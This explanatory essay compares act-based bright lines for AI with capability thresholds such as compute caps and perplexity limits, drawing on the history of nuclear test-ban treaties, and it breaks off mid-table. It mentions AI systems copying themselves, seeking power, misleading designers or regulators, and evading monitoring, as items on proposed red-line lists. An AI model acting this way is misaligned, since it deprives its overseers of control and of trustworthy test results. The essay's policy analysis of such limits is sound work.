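# Discrete Acts as Bright Lines for AI

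## Bright lines and the problem of gradual AI capability

A bright line is a limit clear enough that all parties can tell whether someone has crossed it, and know that the others can tell too. The phrase comes from American law, where a bright-line rule leaves a judge little discretion. For example, a motorist over the blood-alcohol limit is guilty even if they were driving steadily.

Governments, AI companies and researchers have been looking for limits of this kind on advanced AI. Their worries range from misuse, such as help with building weapons, to systems that people can no longer control. Many proposals set a capability threshold, which is a limit at some point on a scale of what a system can do, or of a stand-in such as the computing power used to train it. Others draw an act-based line, which is a limit on doing a specified thing, regardless of how the system scores on tests. Such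 acts include publishing a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which let anyone run and alter it), giving a system open internet access or money, letting it copy itself, and removing people from a decision. The lists of AI "red lines" that have appeared since 2024 contain both kinds of limit.

### Why rivals need a limit both can recognise

A vague legal standard such as "reasonable care" can work well enough inside one country because a court can settle disputes about what it means. Rival states such as the United States and China can sign a treaty on AI, but no authority above them can rule that one of them has broken it and enforce the ruling. Such an agreement lasts only while each side prefers keeping it to leaving it, and that depends on what each expects of the other.

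Suppose two governments agree not to build "dangerous" AI. One trains a system that its own experts sincerely think is safe. The other's experts disagree, conclude that the agreement is dead, and start a larger training run. The first government sees that run as the original breach, so the agreement collapses even though neither side cheated. A government that did want to cheat could exploit the same vagueness. Each side must also know that the other has seen any violation, because a government has little to fear from committing one if it thinks its rival has missed it or can pretend to have missed it.

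The American economist Thomas Schelling worked out how rivals find such lines. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he described asking a group of people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York City if they had not agreed on a place or time and could not communicate. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. People picked Grand Central because they expected the other person to pick it, even though it has no special merit as a meeting place. An option chosen for this reason is called a focal point.

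Schelling applied the idea to war. In the Second World War, the main belligerents in Europe kept poison gas off the battlefield through a largely tacit understanding. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), he explained why the rule was "no gas" rather than "some gas". "Some gas" would have raised questions of how much, where and in what circumstances, which enemies who were barely communicating could not have settled.

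Nuclear weapons are the example that writers on AI like to borrow. In explosive power they overlap with ordinary ones: the smallest American warheads of the 1960s yielded the equivalent of ten or twenty tons of TNT, no more than a heavy bomber could carry in conventional bombs. Schelling argued that the gap lay in convention, because everyone had come to treat any nuclear explosion as a different kind of act. Strategists call a gap like this a firebreak, after the strip of cleared ground that keeps a small fire from becoming a large one. His Nobel lecture of 2005 marked sixty years in which no state had used a nuclear weapon in war, and recalled how shaky the convention once looked. In 1953 the US Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, wanted to break down what he considered a false distinction between atomic and other weapons. By 1964 President Lyndon Johnson was insisting that there was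 no such thing as a conventional nuclear weapon. Dulles had a point about yield. The distinction survived anyway, since anyone could see it and governments kept behaving as if it mattered. (Negotiators met a related choice over nuclear tests, which a treaty can forbid outright or limit by size.)

### The continuity argument

AI capability seems to have no comparable gap. Developers build a large language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for solving problems, writing code and behaving as a useful assistant. More computing power, more data and better algorithms all improve the result, and a developer can add any of them in any amount it can afford. A slightly larger training run gives a slightly better model, and nothing marks the run at which the model becomes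 dangerous.

A good scale for measuring capability also does little to show where to draw the line. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, relays a remark the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made when OpenAI published its models' scores for text prediction in November 2026. He said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which scores. The pace of progress does change, but faster progress can still be gradual. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index, which combines many tests into one number, rose steadily but about 90% faster after April 2024 than before.

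The best candidate for a natural break is probably the point at which AI systems can do AI research without people, and so build their own successors. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) want to halt development before that point, though they call the distance to it unclear. Developers may also reach it gradually. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) plans to track the share of model development work that AI does, which can rise from 30% to 40% without any identifiable event.

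*Schelling points in the AGI policy space*, an essay from the online debate about AI risk, argues that the slogan "Shut it all down" is a focal point, but that a ban on training above some number of operations is not one until the number becomes a "Schelling number". Until then, people can ask why the limit is not ten times higher or lower, and everyone with an interest in the answer will press for the figure that suits them. But arbitrary figures can become focal points. Nearly all states now accept that a territorial sea can extend up to twelve nautical miles from the coast, though nothing in the water changes at that distance and many states once favoured three.

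So a capability threshold does not fail just because it is arbitrary. But the maritime limit has two advantages that an AI limit may lack. A navigator and a coastguard can both measure the distance to within metres, and the length of a mile does not change from year to year.

### Training compute as the limit

Scher and Abecassis work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of human extinction from AI. Under their draft treaty of November 2025, a coalition led by the United States and China would forbid any training run above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP, the arithmetic steps chips perform). Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Scher and colleagues estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴,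 so the treaty would prohibit training either model again.

A large advantage of compute as a yardstick is that it leaves physical traces. Frontier training takes thousands of specialised chips from a concentrated supply chain, and inspectors can locate those chips and monitor their use without testing any models. The draft therefore forbids clusters of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

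The specific number is harder to defend. The draft sets the cap low because, by its own account, nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous capabilities. It also acknowledges that the same cap will allow more capable models each year as algorithms and data improve. The parties could revise the cap, but each revision would reopen the argument over where to set it.

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. According to IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), he warned that a regulatory threshold at 10²⁶ alone could miss capable models. Anthropic had called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported SB 53, a California law on frontier AI. Since June it has recommended 10²⁵.

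In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) took this as bad news for most plans that rely on tracking compute, since developers with small, unmonitored clusters might soon be able to train dangerous models, if they cannot already. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" leaves room for the strongest Claude models to have used more. MIRI's cap is also a hundred times lower than 10²⁶, so nothing McCandlish disclosed shows that a frontier model falls below it. The disclosure does more to weaken the hope that one figure will become a convention, because a developer that had backed one number soon wanted another ten times lower.

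### Perplexity as the limit

OpenAI's proposal measures the model itself. On 22 November 2026, its chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) for comparing developers by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*.

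The calculation is simple. A model reads a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and gives a probability to each token that might come next. Let pᵢ be the probability it gave to the token that did come next at position i, in a text of N tokens. Then

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ, and perplexity = e^loss.

A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, and one that always gave it a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4. Lower perplexity is better, so a limit on capability is a minimum perplexity.

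Altman and Brockman want AI developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed people, and to prove that their safeguards are adequate before passing each limit. They call perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ". Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. They would make the first limit depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do, which is a matter of judgement.

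Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the data, published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. But a limit based on loss would miss much recent progress, because loss describes a model before reinforcement learning, the stage that produced that progress. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, about 0.876, but scores only 137. A limit at 0.89 would have barred GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

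Kaplan concludes that loss indicates the least a model can do, not the most. A cap might also push developers towards smaller pretrained models with heavier reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. Lorica highlights another worry in Kaplan's reply, that developers could use the waiting time to find better ways to train.

Loss figures from different companies cannot be compared directly either, because each company measures its models on its own data and in its own units. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think an outside body could fix this fairly easily with a shared set of test texts. They worry more that developers could game the measure. For example, a developer could build an extremely capable model that never produces the letter Z. The model would give any token containing a Z a probability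 of zero, and because −ln 0 is infinite, its perplexity would be infinite and it would rank as the weakest model in the world. Auditors would spot that trick, but subtler ones exist, and it may be unclear whether some changes in training method count as gaming. Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal because an imperfect standard gains time and the parties can amend it.

That is a reasonable case for a pacing measure, but a weaker one for a bright line, which needs the parties to agree today on what counts as a breach. Kaplan's alternative would combine a capability score taken after all training with tests of a model's ability to evade monitoring, and would also track how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors would work inside the companies to check the figures. These measures are closer to what people fear, but they also give the parties more figures to dispute.

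### A limit of 100 and an error of 10

Two rival states might agree, for example, that neither will build a system that scores above 100 on some index. Each would have to estimate the other's score from outside, and each estimate could be wrong by up to 10 points in either direction.

If the limit is 100 and estimates can be off by up to 10 points either way, a state that estimates its rival's score at 109 cannot prove a breach, because the true score could be as low as 99. It would need an estimate above 110. A system with a true score of 109 could produce any estimate from 99 to 119, so its owner has a fair chance of escaping. The observer can be certain of proving a breach only when the true score exceeds 120, because even an estimate 10 points too low would then be above 110. Breaches with true scores above 100 and up to 120 may therefore go unproven.

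Honest parties also suffer, because a system at 95 can look like one at 105. A state that suspects its rival has reached 109 has a reason to do the same. Neither state knows the other's estimate, so they lack the shared knowledge that makes a line bright, even when both estimates are right. The parties could instead agree on a limit of 80, which would make a breach provable for every system above 100. But they would give up twenty points of capability that both may want, and they would still dispute whether systems between 80 and 100 were in breach.

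Real indices have errors of this kind. Epoch AI gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 153.99, with a range from 151.54 to 158.38. A cap at 155 would fall inside that range. A rival's unreleased system would be harder to judge, because outsiders could not use and test it as they can Gemini 3 Pro. The difficulty may also be growing. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, who test models at the research group METR, find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

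### The case for acts, and the scope condition

Publishing a model's weights is a discrete act that has either happened or not. Observers can still miss an act or learn of it late, and some acts are much easier for outsiders to see than others. But two observers with the same evidence will seldom disagree about whether an act happened, and a party that commits one cannot claim it exceeded the limit only slightly. Negotiators who draw the line at an act also don't have to forecast which capability score is dangerous. Several of the proposed acts could let a capable system do harm or escape human control, so banning them may help even if everyone has misjudged the system.

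One drawback is that such a line does not limit capability. A company could privately train a far stronger model without publishing or connecting anything, and its rivals might fear that model more than anything it had released.

The main difficulty is the scope condition, the part of a rule that determines which AI systems it covers. Publishing the weights of a system that could help an amateur make a biological weapon might endanger a great many people, while the same act endangers nobody if the system is a spam filter. A sensible rule would therefore forbid publication only for systems above some capability threshold. The parties who turned to acts to escape the argument over 100 and 109 would then have the same argument about which systems the rule covers.

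MIRI's draft treaty has this problem. Because better algorithms could make a cap on compute ineffective, Scher and colleagues would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence. Doing research is an act, but experts could disagree for years about whether a paper on cheaper training methods advances towards superintelligence.

The nuclear firebreak avoids all this because it has no scope condition. It covers every warhead, including some that would do less damage than a conventional raid, and including them has only modest drawbacks. Covering everything in AI would have much greater drawbacks, because developers publish the weights of many harmless models that researchers and small companies depend on, and ordinary AI products browse the web for their users.

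Still, a scope condition can work even if it is cruder than a cap. If a rule covers a few enormous systems and exempts thousands of small ones, hardly any systems are near the border, so errors of ten points rarely matter. But more systems will approach the border as smaller models improve, which is the trend McCandlish described. Negotiators could instead list the covered models or companies by name. Nobody would dispute who was on the list, but a new company could train a new model outside it, and somebody would need the authority to add names. Neither approach removes the threshold permanently, but both may prevent daily disputes over it for long enough to be useful, depending on the act.

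Whether a particular act could serve as a bright line turns on five questions.

1. Is the act yes-or-no? Some acts that sound discrete contain a hidden scale. "Internet access" might mean reading a fixed set of pages or sending messages to anyone in the world.

2. Does it mark a difference in kind? The two sides of the line should differ in a way that people notice without instruction, as they do with nuclear weapons. Otherwise the line is one more arbitrary choice, and the parties have to build the convention from nothing.

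3. Who can see it, and when? The public sees some acts within minutes. Others leave traces only inside a company's own computers, where a rival may find them months later or never.

4. Can it be undone? If an act is reversible, the parties can treat an early breach as a mistake and repair it. Where it is not, as when thousands of strangers have downloaded a file, detection comes too late to prevent anything and can only support a penalty.

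5. Can it be approached in small steps? A company might let a system spend ten dollars with a person's approval, then a hundred, then a hundred without approval below some daily total, until the system controls an account and no single step looked like a breach.

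## Nuclear testing: limits on an act compared with limits on size

Treaties of 1963 and 1996 ban certain nuclear explosions whatever their size, and a 1974 treaty capped the size of tests. Washington and Moscow signed all three, so they make about as fair a comparison as one can find in history. The two bans caused fewer disputes than the cap over where the line was. But the 1963 ban proved to contain a vague term, and a state could hope to break the 1996 ban undetected.

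### The 1963 ban and the dispute over inspections

In March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected a yield (explosive energy) equal to eight million tons of TNT, but the actual yield was about fifteen million. Fallout sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat and the people of a nearby atoll. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space*, alarm over fallout drove negotiations that began in 1955 and took eight years.

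Verification was the main obstacle to a test ban. In 1956 the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, argued that a ban needed no inspectors, because no state could explode a nuclear device without other countries recording it. President Eisenhower replied that this was true only of the largest weapons. Wind carries radioactive debris from an open-air test abroad, but an underground test may give outsiders only seismic waves, which earthquakes also produce. In 1958 experts from both blocs designed a network of 170 to 180 stations on land and ten on ships, and agreed that inspectors would still need to visit the sites of some events. New American tests then showed that the proposed methods for telling explosions from earthquakes worked less well than the experts had thought.

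The United States and the Soviet Union bargained over the number of inspection visits. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev wrote to President Kennedy in December 1962 that he might accept two or three a year. The Americans came down to seven, and Khrushchev would not go above three. They also disagreed about how large an area inspectors could search, who would be on the teams and which events would justify a visit.

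Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that both figures, three inspections and seven, came from political judgements about how much uncertainty a government could accept, not from seismologists. Inspections also gave opportunities for spying. Three and seven were points on a scale with no obvious stopping place, much like two proposed caps on AI capability.

In July 1963 Khrushchev proposed banning nuclear tests only in the air, in space and under water, where both sides thought their existing instruments could detect them. Leaving out underground tests removed the need for inspectors, and the negotiators finished in ten days.

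The treaty forbids any nuclear explosion in those three environments. It covers peaceful explosions, such as blasting out a harbour, because outsiders could not reliably tell them from weapon tests. This meant that nobody had to judge a device's size or purpose. Each side monitored the other from outside its territory. The US Air Force ran a worldwide network that detected sound, seismic waves and radioactivity, and the US government secretly arranged with the British government to extend it.

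The United States and the Soviet Union carried out more than 550 atmospheric tests before they signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in 1963, and none afterwards. France and China refused to sign and kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980.

The vague term was "radioactive debris." The treaty forbids underground tests that cause such debris to be present outside the testing state's borders. The National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013), a collection of declassified documents, shows that the negotiators never settled what counted as debris. Moscow took it to mean particles, while Washington included gases. In January 1965 the Americans collected material in the Far East from a Soviet underground test, and the Soviet ambassador denied that any debris had crossed the border. In December 1970 an American test named Baneberry threw up a cloud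 8,000 feet high, and Canada detected particles from it.

Both governments kept most of these incidents quiet, under what a State Department document called a "gentleman's agreement". The treaty survived, probably because both sides had leaks and neither gained anything from them.

The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty did little to restrain weapons development. In October 1966 the Soviet Union conducted an underground test of about 1.2 megatons, roughly ninety times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The United States could object to the radioactive material that leaked from the test, but the treaty did not limit the size of underground explosions.

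### The 1974 limit of 150 kilotons

A decade later, the United States still would not accept a complete ban without on-site inspections, and the Soviet Union still refused them. In July 1974, President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev agreed instead to limit the size of tests. From March 1976, neither country would conduct an underground weapon test with a yield above 150 kilotons, equal to 150,000 tons of TNT.

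*Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*, a 1976 White House release, describes how each side would check the other. Each would rely on its own instruments, and both promised not to interfere with the other's. After ratifying the treaty, the two sides would also exchange maps of their test sites, data on the rock, and the yields of two past tests from each distinct area, so that each could calibrate its readings.

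The Threshold Test Ban Treaty did not cover peaceful explosions. A nuclear device for digging canals works like a weapon, so the parties needed a second treaty, signed in 1976, to put the same cap on the size of peaceful explosions. They separated the two kinds by location, so any nuclear explosion at a declared test site counted as a weapon test.

Designers cannot predict a test's yield exactly, so the two governments agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches of the cap each year would not count as violations.

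### Estimating the size of an explosion

Monitoring an underground test takes three steps: detecting an event, identifying it as a nuclear explosion and estimating its yield. According to *Seismic methods for verifying test ban treaties*, a conference paper from the late 1980s, the first two steps were easy and the third was "remarkably contentious" for a limit of 150 kilotons.

To estimate a yield, seismologists measure the height of a particular wave on the recording and correct it for distance. The result is a magnitude, m, which rises with the logarithm of the yield Y:

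m = a + b × log₁₀ Y

They find the constants a and b from explosions of known yield. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988) explains that the Americans had calibrated this relationship for their own test site in Nevada. The rock deep under Nevada is hot and absorbs much of the waves' energy. The rock under the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan is cold and solid and transmits the waves strongly, so an identical explosion there gives a higher magnitude.

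A small difference in magnitude makes a large difference in the estimated yield. Suppose b is 0.75, a typical value, and the Soviet rock adds 0.3 to the magnitude. An analyst who applies the Nevada constants will overestimate every Soviet yield by a factor of 10^(0.3/0.75), or about 2.5, so a lawful test of 150 kilotons will look like one of about 375 kilotons.

Random error remains after correcting for the rock. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, reported that officials usually put the uncertainty at a factor of two, meaning that the true yield lies between half and twice the estimate in 95 cases out of 100. For a test estimated at 150 kilotons, that range is 75 to 300 kilotons. Newer methods could reduce the factor to about 1.5. Calibration at the Soviet site might reduce it to 1.3, as in Nevada, which would narrow the range for the same test to roughly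 115 to 195 kilotons.

### The accusations of the 1980s

In March 1987 the Reagan administration told Congress that several Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the 150-kiloton limit. In *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, Evernden and Marsh (1987) argued that the charge rested on a failure to allow properly for the difference in geology between the US and Soviet test sites.

The Office of Technology Assessment found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 could have best estimates above the 150-kiloton limit, depending on the method. The same methods put about as many American tests above the limit. Measurement error should produce such results, since about half of all tests at exactly 150 kilotons will measure as larger. Statistical studies of the whole Soviet series concluded that it was consistent with compliance.

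The US Senate had declined to approve the treaty, partly because of doubts that anyone could measure Soviet tests accurately enough, but the calibration data that would have improved the measurements were due only on ratification. In December 1987 the Soviet government agreed to let the Americans measure one or two explosions at its test site with CORRTEX, a method that uses a cable in a hole beside the device. The shock wave crushes the cable, and the wave's speed indicates the yield. The treaty came into force in December 1990, more than sixteen years after Nixon and Brezhnev signed it.

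The Office of Technology Assessment also made a good argument for caps, pointing out that random error hides cheating less well than it seems to. Suppose a state keeps testing at 300 kilotons and the uncertainty is a factor of two. Each test has an even chance of giving an estimate above 300, which would be very hard to explain as a lawful test. If the errors are independent, the chance of getting through five tests without such an estimate is only 1 in 32. But this protection depends on repeated tests, and a developer building a single AI system above a cap would take the risk only once.

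### The 1996 ban and the meaning of zero

A complete ban removes the need to estimate yields, because any confirmed nuclear explosion is a breach. The UN General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Testing and Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT) Timeline* lists 187 signatories, and Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026) reports that a 179th country recently ratified. The treaty is still not in force, because all 44 states named in it must ratify it first. The United States and China have signed but not ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

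States have mostly behaved as if the ban applied. At least eight countries have together set off more than 2,000 nuclear explosions since 1945. The United States stopped in 1992 and China in 1996, and India and Pakistan each conducted only a short series in 1998. North Korea is the only country to have tested openly since then, most recently in 2017. The older powers gave up less than this suggests, because they already had working designs. Still, "no tests" has become a focal point even without the force of law. The United States and the Soviet Union also considered themselves bound by the 150-kiloton cap for years before ratifying it, but they argued over whether Soviet tests exceeded it.

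The difficulty is with the smallest explosions. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* that the negotiators all understood a nuclear explosion to be one with a self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction. In a chain reaction, neutrons from one splitting atom split others. If each split causes k more on average, one split leads to about kⁿ after n rounds, so the reaction dies away when k is below 1 and grows when k is above 1. Weapons laboratories may therefore run experiments that keep k below 1, but may not let it rise above 1 even if the energy released equals only a few kilograms of TNT.

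That is a difference in kind, but a distant seismometer cannot detect it. The treaty's monitoring network can detect explosions of about 500 tons and above anywhere, and smaller ones in some places. Inspectors could visit a suspicious site to check for explosions below that size, but only after the treaty comes into force. For now they can only practise, as about 250 experts from more than 60 countries did in Namibia in November 2026, according to Kommersant's *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026).

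In 2019 the US State Department said that Russia had probably conducted "nuclear weapons-related tests" at its Arctic site, Novaya Zemlya, at some point between 1995 and 2018. Russia denied breaking its moratorium. American military intelligence had made a similar charge and implied that Russia might read the test-ban treaty more loosely. The Arms Control Association, a Washington group that supports the treaty, replied that all the recognised nuclear powers had publicly affirmed that it bans nuclear explosions of any yield. The group suggested that American and Russian experts visit each other's test sites.

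The accusation against China is more specific. In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, said that China had conducted a nuclear explosive test on 22 June 2020 and was preparing others with yields in the hundreds of tons. He said China had muffled its testing by decoupling, or setting off the device in a large underground cavity so that less of the energy enters the rock. China called the accusation "completely groundless" and a pretext for the United States to resume testing. President Donald Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would test "on an equal basis" with other countries.

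Monitoring data have not settled whether there was a test. The international network recorded two very small events twelve seconds apart that day, but its head, Robert Floyd, said they were far too small for its data to show what caused them. The Norwegian seismology foundation NORSAR found a signal with some features of an explosion, but earthquakes can produce the same pattern, and NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute a test. Liang cites a 2012 study by the US National Academies, which estimated that decoupling in hard rock, such as the granite at China's old test site, reduces the apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40. A 300-ton test would then look like one of about 8 to 15 tons.

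In the 1980s, Washington and Moscow agreed that the tests had taken place but disagreed about their size. Washington and Beijing now agree that any test would breach the ban but disagree about whether one happened. This dispute is narrower, and better evidence could settle it. Trevithick (2026) reports in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* that the United States set off conventional explosives in a tunnel at the end of September 2026 to learn how to detect such tests.

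Smaller hidden tests also have less military value. The National Academies study found that tests between 100 tons and one kiloton could help a state improve its weapon designs, while a barely supercritical experiment would mostly help with safety checks and computer models. So a ban may be worth having even if small violations go undetected, a view the Office of Technology Assessment shared.

Suspicion of testing can do more harm than the tests themselves if it gives other states a reason to resume testing. In September 2026, Russia's foreign ministry said that American statements about preparing to test threatened the moratorium (RIA Novosti, *МИД прокомментировал заявления США о подготовке к ядерным испытаниям*, 2026). In November, the Russian envoy Mikhail Ulyanov said that Moscow was keeping to its moratorium but would respond if the United States tested (Vedomosti, *Постпред России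 пригрозил ответом в случае возобновления ядерных испытаний в США*, 2026).

### When a state becomes a nuclear power

Outsiders judging when a country has become a nuclear power must also choose between an act and a quantity. The political scientist Jacques Hymans argues for the act, a test explosion. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 also uses this marker, recognising as nuclear-weapon states only countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967.

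*Red Lines and Green Lights* (Lebovic, 2016) sets out the case for drawing the line at a nuclear test instead of an earlier stage. States have regularly shown that they have nuclear weapons by testing one, and outsiders can recognise a test from a distance. Earlier stages are much harder to interpret. Japan holds a large stock of fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that can fuel a bomb, without having decided to build one. A state with plenty of material may also fail to make a weapon work, as North Korea's early trouble with its tests suggests. If others treat a country as guilty once it has the material, it has less reason to refrain from building a weapon.

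Israel is an exception because it acquired weapons without an acknowledged test, and Lebovic thinks its case may be unique. American intelligence assessments disagreed about whether a test was necessary. In 1957 the CIA thought a country could do without one if it wanted only a crude bomb of the Hiroshima type, while a 1964 committee called at least one test "mandatory". India raised another problem in 1974 when it described its first nuclear explosion as peaceful, and the international reaction was mild.

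Lebovic thinks the best objection is that a test may come too late. A country could enrich enough uranium for several bombs, then disperse and hide it before testing. An attacker who had waited for the test would face many more targets, and perhaps a few usable weapons.

The argument for limiting nuclear material instead is that once a country has enough for a bomb, most of the hard work is over and the remaining steps are easier to hide. At the United Nations in 2012, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, drew a red line for Iran at enough medium-enriched uranium for one bomb. But some countries without nuclear weapons hold large stocks of material, and others could produce them quickly. Measuring material can also miss the more important trend. Lebovic notes that while attention was on Iran's uranium enriched to 20%, its expansion of centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium)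 was at least as great a threat.

Lebovic thinks neither marker matters much, because governments place their red lines according to what they think a country intends. Japan and South Korea were closer to a bomb than Iran by several technical measures, but Washington did not threaten them. Officials who thought Iran had little use for a bomb preferred a distant or vague line, and those who thought it would use one to attack or coerce its neighbours wanted a much closer line. A precise line also has drawbacks for the government that draws it, since the other side can move right up to it and any breach forces the government to choose between acting and losing credibility.

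Lebovic probably understates how much an agreed marker can help parties that distrust each other's intentions, as the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty did. But he is right that a frightened state may act before its rival crosses the marker. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment sites, although Iran had never tested a nuclear device.

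## The red lines proposed for AI since 2024

Governments negotiated the nuclear limits, but the best-known red lines for AI come from two lists by scientists and campaigners, who hope governments will turn them into law.

### The Beijing statement

In March 2024, scientists from China and Western countries met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings on catastrophic risk. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, both winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Under IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), no AI system should:

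- be able to copy or improve itself unless people explicitly approve and help, which also rules out building new systems at least as capable as itself;
- take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence;
- substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions;
- be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm;
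- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines.

The line on deception protects the other four, because a system that can fool its testers makes their results worthless.

The statement proposes that governments register models and training runs above certain thresholds of compute or capability. Developers would have to show through testing, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proof that their systems will not cross the lines. Countries whose rules failed an international audit would lose access to global markets.

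### The Global Call and its deadline

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* appeared on 22 September 2025, during the UN General Assembly. It urges governments to agree on red lines, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, both nonprofits, manage the campaign.

More than 200 prominent people and 50 organisations signed at the launch, and those totals have since passed 300 people and 90 organisations. The signatories include Bengio, his fellow Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton, the former Irish president Mary Robinson and the former Colombian president Juan Manuel Santos. Employees of the leading AI companies also signed, including Jakub Pachocki, the OpenAI scientist who later proposed perplexity as a common measure, and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's head of information security. Their employers have not signed,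 but the Chinese developer Z.ai has.

The call does not specify any red lines, but the campaign's website originally gave eight examples, including AI control of nuclear launches and systems that nobody can switch off. By July 2026, the campaign had added two more. It says that it does not endorse any of them in particular, and that scientists and diplomats should settle the definitions.

CeSIA's research agenda for that work calls for studies of the benefits and drawbacks of each possible red line, draft treaty language, verification methods and a public tracker of how close AI systems are to each line. It also proposes merging the limits that AI companies have set for themselves, which will take some work because OpenAI and Anthropic define dangerous acceleration of AI research in different units. CeSIA warns that some red lines could do more harm than good. OpenAI was nervous about releasing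 GPT-2 in 2019, but a ban on models at the level of its successor, GPT-3, would probably have been a mistake.

The campaign held six workshops in five countries within six months and reached diplomats from more than twenty countries. The same six worries came up each time: help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and harm to children. Soon after the launch, the UN Security Council debated AI. CeSIA's director, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, wrote on LessWrong in *Charbel Raphael's Shortform* that nearly every member favoured regulation or some red lines. The United States rejected "centralized global governance".

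The US position has not softened since. In September 2026, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). Earlier that month, the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, had called for agreed international red lines (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*).

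An agreement by the end of 2026 looks out of reach. On 23 November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). That timetable would end almost eleven months after the campaign's deadline. In the 2025 Security Council debate he had wanted a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026, but on 24 November 2026 he was still urging states to start negotiating one (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). The campaign's fallback for December 2026 was a General Assembly resolution or a ministerial statement, but either would only have opened negotiations.

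### Sorting the proposals

The campaign divides its examples into limits on uses, meaning what people do with AI, and limits on behaviours. Its website explains behaviours as what AI systems can do, but *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a supportive essay on the OECD's AI policy site, explains them as actions a system must never take. These explanations differ because a system may be able to do something without doing it.

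The proposed red lines are better divided into acts, capabilities and outcomes. Letting a system do a forbidden thing counts here as an act. An outcome line depends on an effect, such as a user being fooled. Nearly all the Global Call's examples begin by prohibiting "development", "deployment" or "use", so each must be classified by the words that distinguish a forbidden system or use from a permitted one.

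| Proposed limit | List | Deciding words | Kind of line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-copying and self-improvement | Beijing | "be able to" | Capability |
| Power seeking | Beijing | "take actions", "unduly" | Act |
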